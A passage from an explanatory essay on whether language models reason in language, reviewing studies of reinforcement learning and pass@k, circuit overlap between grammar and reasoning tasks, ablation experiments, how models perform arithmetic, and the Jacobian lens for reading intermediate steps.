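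Better imitation of human text therefore can't explain R1-Zero's improvement. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes a researcher who said that "pure reinforcement learning" can produce very high performance. But "pure" here means only that the developers supplied no worked solutions at this stage. The model had already read a vast amount of text and could already solve some of the problems.

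### New ability or better use of old ability?

Reward training might teach a model to solve new kinds of problem, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

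$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A test's overall pass@k is the average of the pass@k scores on its problems. Suppose a test has ten problems. Model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Model B has a 90% chance on six problems and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

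Model B is far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but Model A can solve more of the problems and overtakes Model B at 18 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions that had also had reward training. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights could solve about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reward training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training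 made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but left them able to solve fewer problems overall.

Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems they checked and for five of the six AIME problems. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. So guessing does not explain the whole result, though they checked very few AIME problems.

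Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised a small model's pass@k well above that of its base model, however many attempts they allowed. Here, reading text did extend what a model could do. But the text came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself received reward training, so the experiment doesn't show that human writing could have the same effect.

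The distinction between ability and reliability is less clear for long problems. If a solution needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole solution will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the solution will succeed about 60% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of its reach. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

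*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A curriculum would help because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. For example, a model that fails every geometry problem requiring a quadratic equation might start to solve some after practising quadratics. People would still choose the problems but would not have to write the solutions, so an ability gained this way would not come from imitating text.

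A model trained with a curriculum still needs pretraining, because it must be able to solve the first problems at least some of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning. Pretraining on text provides much of that exposure.

Yue and colleagues left open whether reward training on a much larger scale could surpass the base model, and their largest models were small by current standards. The solution to the unit distance problem in May 2026 shows that a model can now find a proof that was not in its training text, but not which stage of training made this possible. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model from before reward training, with a comparable number of attempts.

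## Do language models use different parts for grammar and for reasoning?

A model could learn grammar and arithmetic from the same text and still handle them with different neurons. This possibility concerns the mechanism sense of "language task". It is easier to study in a model than in a brain because researchers can record every neuron in a model and overwrite any of them. Working out which neurons a task depends on is still hard, and different methods have given different answers.

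### Borrowing the method of brain scans

Neuroscientists locate the human language network by comparing brain responses to sentences and to made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same comparison to language models and picked out the units (the individual numbers in each layer's output) whose activity differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero made the models worse at language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

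Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the contrast localizer method more thoroughly on reasoning, in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find units for mathematics, they compared activity on hard sums with activity on easy ones. Zeroing the 1% of units ranked highest by this comparison harmed mathematics performance no more than zeroing random units. On one mathematics test, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did more harm. Zeroing the units found using sums also harmed social reasoning more than zeroing those found using stories about people's false beliefs.

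A search for large differences in activity can find units that respond strongly to a task without affecting the answer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that it also tends to find a few units with values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Zeroing those units may severely impair the model on any task, so AlKhamissi and colleagues may have damaged the model in general rather than a language network.

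### Scoring parts by their effect on the answer

Later studies measure how much each part of a model affects its answer. They use pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, chosen so that the correct answer changes. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should be "is". Each neuron $i$ then gets a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

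Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, the number it produces, and $m$ measures how much more likely the model is to produce "are" than "is". The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.2. The activations differ by 2.5, so the neuron's score is 2.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. A neuron with the same difference in activation but no effect on the verb would score zero.

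The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value from the other sentence. Measuring the effect directly would take a separate run for each neuron, and a large model has more than a million. The same calculation works for the connections between a model's larger parts, its feed-forward blocks and attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism). The connections with the highest scores make up the circuit for the task.

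To compare the circuits for two tasks, researchers divide the number of parts the circuits share by the number of parts that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 1,000 connections each that share 60 contain 1,940 different connections in total, so their overlap is 60/1,940, or about 3%. That is about six times the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of 1,000 connections from a model with 100,000 would share only about 10, an overlap of 0.5%.

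Overlap counts a vital connection and a trivial one equally. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this by testing how well the circuit for one task performs another. To test a grammar circuit on sums, researchers give the model a sum and leave the grammar circuit's connections alone, but feed every other connection the values it would have for the alternative sum. The score is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

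where $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_0$ is that preference when the model reads the alternative sum, and $m_C$ is the preference when only the circuit still carries the original sum. If $m$ is 5, $m_0$ is −5 and $m_C$ is 3.5, then $F$ is 8.5/10, or 0.85. A score near 1 means that the circuit is enough for the task, and a score near 0 means that it contributes almost nothing.

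### Ten tasks in five models

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that separate machinery for language and reasoning might form during training. Hanna and colleagues looked for this separation in five models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. Five of their tasks tested formal competence, including verb agreement, the plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults") and categories (roses are a type of flower). The other five tested functional competence. In one, the model had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. In others, it had to keep track of which object was in which box or name a country's capital.

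The smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on each task contained, on average, from 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections. The median overlap was 15% between the circuits for two formal tasks, 11% for two functional tasks, and 11% for a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap, 43%, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. If models had a single network for language, the circuits for the formal tasks should instead have overlapped heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest.

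This differs from the human language network, which responds to both grammar and word meanings. But some parts of grammar may be more unified than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of agreement depend on shared units, although it identified the units by their activity, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did.

Hanna and colleagues found that the functional circuits did not simply contain the circuits for grammar, even though a model has to read every problem. They also tested two tasks that involve no grammar: sums in digits, such as "25 + 3 =", and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 9% on average. Much of what all the circuits shared was a "backbone" of feed-forward blocks running from the first layer to the last. Leaving out these shared connections cut the circuits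 to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. Its median was 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. All four scores are low, so no circuit was much use for another task. Still, when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own group. The grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole blocks and heads or with single neurons.

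The researchers argue that faithfulness is the better measure because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. If so, formal tasks share some important parts even though their circuits mostly differ. But the study included only one task that tested formal reasoning in words, and it tested sums in only one model, so it provides more evidence about grammar than about mathematics.

### Sums and sentences

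Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors that models produce for sums and for ordinary text. They collected the last token's vector from each of 300 sums, most of them spelled out in English or Chinese, and 700 other texts, including questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. In Google's Gemma 2, it correctly classified 100% of the inputs it had not seen, at every layer after the initial conversion of tokens into vectors.

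The result is weaker evidence for separate parts than it seems, because the method also perfectly separated sums written in digits from sums written in words. A vector can reflect any consistent difference between two sets of inputs, even if the model doesn't use that difference. Kisako and colleagues acknowledged that stronger evidence would require damaging one ability without damaging the other.

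They also found that school word problems, such as how many bolts of cloth a robe takes, always fell on the language side of the boundary. They concluded that the arithmetic region was no longer in use for these problems, but their next study gives reason to doubt this.

In that study, from October 2026, Kisako and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models. The tasks included sums, grammar and two kinds of parsing, which means working out which elements belong together. In "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to identify "2 * 5" as the first part to calculate. In sentences, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". Nakai and Okanoya's brain scans had suggested that people use one system for both kinds of structure, so these tasks were the most likely to reveal a shared system in the models.

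The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each circuit consists of the top 2.5% of connections.

| Circuit found with | Sum in digits | Spelling out a sum | Parsing a sum | Parsing a sentence | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sum in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
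| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The two circuits for sums did about equally well at sums written in digits and contributed nothing to verb agreement. Neither parsing circuit helped much with the other kind of parsing, so there was little sign of a shared system for structure.

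The separation between calculating a sum and spelling it out is less certain than the separation between calculating and grammar. The circuit for spelling out a sum scored 0.48 at calculating it, not far below the calculation circuit's 0.60. Kisako and colleagues suspected that the fixed circuit size had added connections that spelling out does not need. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling-out circuit did worse at other tasks.

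In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the verb-agreement circuit scored 0.40 at parsing sums, close to the sum-parsing circuit's 0.51. The scores may be close partly because the test checked only the first token of each answer, which for "2 * 5" is "2". When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, most grammar circuits did worse at parsing sums.

In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for word problems scored 0.60 on sums written in digits, the same as the circuit found using those sums. This suggests that word problems and bare sums share important parts of the model, even though their vectors fall on different sides of a boundary. But the evidence is weak, because the models had to answer immediately and got only 11% to 37% of the word problems right, so their circuits for word problems may not show how a model solves one correctly.

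### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues carried out the largest of these comparisons in August 2026. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains:

- **Language (8 tasks):** agreement, plurals of invented words and categories. "Some customers know these" should continue with "men", and "Some customers know this" with "man".
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** arithmetic, equations, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Many of the arithmetic and logic tasks came in both words and symbols.
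- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** whether a rubber duck floats or an iron chain sinks, for example.
- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition, for example.

The study kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, scored every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, and took the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined set of neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. For two sets of 1,000 neurons, that would be about 230 shared neurons within a domain and about 60 across domains.

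Han and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affected accuracy. While the model performed one task, they took the top neurons for another task and set them to the values they would have on the alternative version of the task being performed. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

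| Domain of the overwritten neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

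Language neurons were the most specialised. Overwriting them lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by slightly less than half a point elsewhere. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Both overlap and accuracy showed the division in each of the six models, so the averages are not due to any single model.

The neurons for the four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, but only language neurons were common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that a model first uses language neurons to interpret a problem and then passes the result to reasoning neurons. The locations of the neurons are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not trace information from the language neurons to the reasoning neurons.

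In one demonstration, a model was asked how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right in faulty English when its top language neurons were set to zero, and drew wrong conclusions in good English when its top physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead. This is a single example, and the effect was visible only when the top 5% of neurons were set to zero.

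### Could shared vocabulary explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. For example, physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond only to a problem's topic might therefore produce the same four groups without doing any reasoning.

Han and colleagues first checked whether the vocabulary of the tasks was enough to produce the four groups by repeating the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but barely separated those three from one another.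 If vocabulary were enough, GPT-2 should have shown all four groups too.

The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and may represent topics less precisely. The scores also measure little when a model ignores the detail that changes the answer.

The researchers checked this more directly by grouping the tasks by similarity in wording or meaning to see whether the same four domains appeared. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the domains and 0 is chance, the grouping by neurons scored 0.78, while groupings by four measures of similarity scored between 0.04 and 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their similarity would predict, but this extra sharing was only about a third as large when the researchers used the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences. Similar meanings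 therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

### How separate are the parts?

The gap depends heavily on how many neurons count as important. When Han and colleagues took the top 0.05% for each task, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. With the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. In one model, overwriting the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, so the damage was no longer confined to one domain. Specialisation seems to be concentrated in a small group of neurons, with many others contributing a little to several kinds of task.

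This may also explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little difference in overlap. Their circuits included a larger share of each model, and formal tasks likewise overlapped with each other about 1.4 times as much as with functional tasks. They also used smaller models and compared connections rather than neurons, so circuit size is not the only difference between the two studies.

Low overlap does not mean two abilities are independent. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% that Han and colleagues found across domains is about 60 times what chance would produce. Kisako and colleagues also warn that a few shared connections can be very important.

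Using pairs of inputs also hides anything that both versions need equally. "One hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five" and "two hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five" have the same grammar, so neurons that handle that grammar will behave much the same for both and score close to zero, however much the model relies on them. The brain scans of people solving syllogisms had the same weakness. Giving language neurons their values from the alternative sum also leaves the grammatical information in place, so the loss of less than half a point does not show that the model could do the sum without processing its grammar.

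Han and colleagues' other ablations are more informative on this point. In a model with 32 billion weights, they set the top language neurons to zero, which removes the information those neurons carry. Scores fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points in other domains. Reasoning therefore survived the loss of these neurons, although the model's grammar was only partly damaged. Setting the top neurons for formal reasoning to zero lowered scores on other formal tasks by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 points in the same model when the researchers used values from the alternative problem. Most of the large losses in the main experiment therefore came from pushing the model towards a wrong answer, rather than from removing something it needed.

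The parallel with the human brain is also less close than it may appear. Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic with logic because they thought both depended on the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that this network did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested directly in a brain scanner.

All these findings also come from short problems. Hanna, Kisako, Han and their colleagues studied how a model chooses the next few tokens without writing out any steps. A proof can take thousands of tokens, and a model writing one in English has to use grammar and logic together throughout. The circuit studies used almost entirely English prompts, and they tested downloadable models that were already behind the best ones when the studies appeared. Han and colleagues found the same division in models with 24 to 123 billion weights,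 so it is not limited to small models, but nobody has shown that it holds in the models that now prove new theorems.

### Giving a model a language disorder

If grammar and reasoning are separate in a language model, it should be possible to give the model something like aphasia without harming its reasoning. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes an attempt to produce the aphasia, but the study did not test reasoning. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's story resemble a patient's. Removing some sets produced broken grammar, as in Broca's aphasia, and removing others produced fluent nonsense, as in Wernicke's aphasia. With 101 heads removed, one Llama model could no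 longer tell the story but still answered that it knew it.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, but the disorders were not very specific. Within the same model, typically 54% of the heads in the smaller of the two aphasia sets were also in the larger one. On new prompts, the damaged models still had trouble with language but almost never showed the intended type of aphasia. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scored damaged models for symptoms from a clinical test and concluded that their pattern of errors does not resemble human patients' errors.

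The damage also extended to questions about general facts and world history, where the probability that the models gave to the correct answer typically fell by more than half. In Han and colleagues' results, language neurons mattered little for other tasks, but this search chose heads only for their effect on a story and did not try to spare other abilities. The questions also tested knowledge rather than mathematics or logic. A better comparison with S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia who could still work out number rules, would be to remove as much of a model's grammar as possible and then give it sums in digits.

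### Mechanism and source

The evidence suggests that, for short problems, models calculate and draw logical conclusions largely with different neurons from those they use for grammar. In the mechanism sense, a simple sum is therefore mostly not a language task for these models. The best evidence comes from the ablations, because they show effects on behaviour, and from the circuits for sums, which work for both digits and words but not for verb agreement.

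Separate neurons alone would not show that arithmetic is not a language skill, because models also use partly separate neurons for different languages. The conclusion depends on arithmetic sharing less with grammar than grammatical tasks share with each other, which Han and colleagues found and Hanna and colleagues found only in part. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared Chinese and English, and reports that removing the neurons most important for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models it tested. The English results were less reliable. Removing the neurons for English had a clear selective effect in few models, so only five of the 17 showed a full double dissociation, and the results changed with the measure of importance. Claims about exactly where an ability is located in a model therefore need support from more than one method.

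This evidence does not show where the reasoning neurons got their abilities. Both they and the grammar neurons developed in models that learned mainly by predicting text, without anyone assigning neurons to grammar or arithmetic beforehand. Han and colleagues suggest that the division arises because it keeps different computations from interfering with each other. For example, predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction and an understanding of motives at the same time. If the same neurons served all three, learning more about one could disrupt the others. A brain might also save energy by using only a few neurons for each task, but a model does not, so energy cannot be the whole explanation for such divisions.

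On this account, models develop different parts for reasoning and grammar by learning from text, so the ablation results are compatible with Lupyan and colleagues' view that models learn to reason through language.

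## Does a language model reason in words?

A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with "95" has written no steps, so it must have done the calculation inside its layers. For longer problems, models usually write a chain of thought before answering. Whether models reason in words (the medium sense of "language task") therefore depends on both what happens inside the layers and what the written steps do.

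### How models add without writing steps

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, can't easily work column by column and borrow from the tens as a child would, because every whole number up to 1,000 is given to it as a single token rather than as separate digits.

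When Llama3-8B solves a subtraction problem, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then build up the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four basic arithmetic operations.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron has to identify 158, because their contributions add up. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, while 148, 155 and 168 get only two each.

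Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining rules could often still produce the right answer, as one would expect if many rules contribute to each result.

The same method explains some of the model's mistakes. Slightly more neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. A collection of rules of thumb can favour the wrong number, whereas the schoolbook method always works when followed correctly. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm. They caution that they chose the types of rule themselves, and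 that models that read one digit at a time may calculate differently.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One path treats the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. It then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

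The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the right one. An estimate of 89 would be too low, because it is closer to 85 than to 95, and the answer would be wrong by 10.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Their trace showed no sign of this schoolbook method. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights to predict the right numbers. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that people also invent explanations for their own choices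 and believe them.

The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles 6 + 9 also helps predict text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year of publication is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The model used the part that handles 6 + 9 to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the part that handles 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. Learning to add can thus help a model predict ordinary documents, even where nobody has written out a sum.

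### Looking for the intermediate steps

A calculation with several steps needs intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique developed at Anthropic, to look for these results. The lens lists the tokens that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

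The researchers compute the lens for each layer as follows:

1. They take the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ that the model has for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would affect the final-layer vectors of that token and all later ones. The resulting grid of rates of change is a Jacobian matrix.
2. They average these matrices over many token positions and 1,000 texts.
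3. They multiply the vector from a new problem by the average matrix, and convert the result into scores for tokens in the same way as the model does after its last layer.

In symbols, the average matrix and the lens are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

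Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because any one text may be unusual. In a text about counting legs, a change in the direction of "spider" might mainly make "eight" more likely, but over a thousand texts on varied subjects, the most consistent effect of the same change should be to make the model more likely to mention spiders.

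The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of a model's internal state that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. The lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers, the intermediate steps in the middle layers, and the token the model is about to write in the last few.

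Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" with 49. The values 21, 42 and 49 began to separate about 71% of the way through the layers. First 21 reached the top of the list, then 42 about 8% of the layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the problem or the answer. If Opus 4.5 adds and multiplies as the smaller models do, each step may depend on many rules of thumb working in parallel, but the steps follow the order that the brackets require.

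A model can also calculate silently while writing about something else. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens might show a by-product of a calculation that takes place elsewhere in the model. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues changed the J-space and observed the effect on the answer. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions:

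$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions. The researchers use $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, to calculate the strength of each direction in the vector $h$. The pair $c$ holds the two strengths, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, if the strengths were 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they would become 1 and 4. The rest of the vector stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

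In a set of 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model finds the animal first and uses it to find the number. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction already includes some of "8" and the swap therefore changes the answer directly.

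Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the model's representation of a concept. The researchers obtained a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values fixed. So the outside part seems to have affected the answer mostly by later changing the J-space.

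The evidence is weaker for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in questions that asked for different facts about one thing. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing and for the language to Chinese. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may do some arithmetic outside the J-space, or the way it represents numbers may not match the directions for the words "three" and "four". The sequence 21, 42, 49 shows that intermediate results can appear in the J-space, but not that all the arithmetic happens there.

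### Are these silent steps words?

The entries in the lens are tokens, which may suggest that models think in words, and some results seem to support this. When a model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long".

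However, the lens can only show tokens, because Gurnee and colleagues built it from the model's vocabulary. If a model used something like a diagram, the lens would show only words connected with it. Its output also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together without forming the statement that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may combine its concepts in ways the lens can't detect. The evidence therefore supports silent steps closely linked to individual words, but not silent sentences. Some tokens are also numbers, such as "21", and few people would call using a number an exercise in English.

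Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the link with words arises because a text model can only produce tokens. Later layers can easily use intermediate results that are in a form close to the output. If they are right, a model that also generates images should develop a partly visual J-space. Thinking in words would then be a consequence of what a model produces rather than a requirement of reasoning, which would fit Hadamard's reports that mathematicians work with images.

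Dehaene and Naccache suggest a different connection with language. They believe that human thought uses a "quasi-symbolic" code, in which continuous brain activity behaves like separate symbols that can combine. This code resembles Fodor's language of thought more than it resembles English. They note that the lens's readings are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring much higher than the rest, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates symbols. They present this connection as something to investigate, since a spiky pattern alone doesn't show that the symbols combine by rules.

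### What survives without the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it in Sonnet 4.5. At each token, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions. They spared any token that the intact model was likely to produce next, so that they would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than simply stop it from giving the answer. They then tested the model on 14 tasks, including these:

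| Scores stayed close to normal | Scores fell below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Questions that need two steps of inference |
| Classifying a text as positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Answering trivia questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

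The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still write fluently, and its predictions for most tokens in ordinary text changed much less.

Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and grammatically but did worse at translation and sonnets. The J-space therefore does not seem to be either the model's language system or a reasoning system separate from language. Gurnee and colleagues instead distinguish automatic processing, which the model can do without the J-space, from flexible processing, in which it has to use an intermediate result for whatever the task requires.

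In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The model therefore relied on the J-space for the identity of the language when it named an author, but not when it continued the text.

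Similarly, the model used its count of the characters in a line of text to decide where to break the line, without any sign of a number in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the answer from 46 to 65. So automatic text prediction can use numerical information too, which means the division isn't between numbers and words.

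This division is compatible with the ablation studies by Han and colleagues, which found separate neurons for grammar and formal reasoning. The J-space consists of directions spread across many units, so a translation could depend on both language neurons and the J-space. A simple sum might use neurons specialised for arithmetic and hardly use the J-space.

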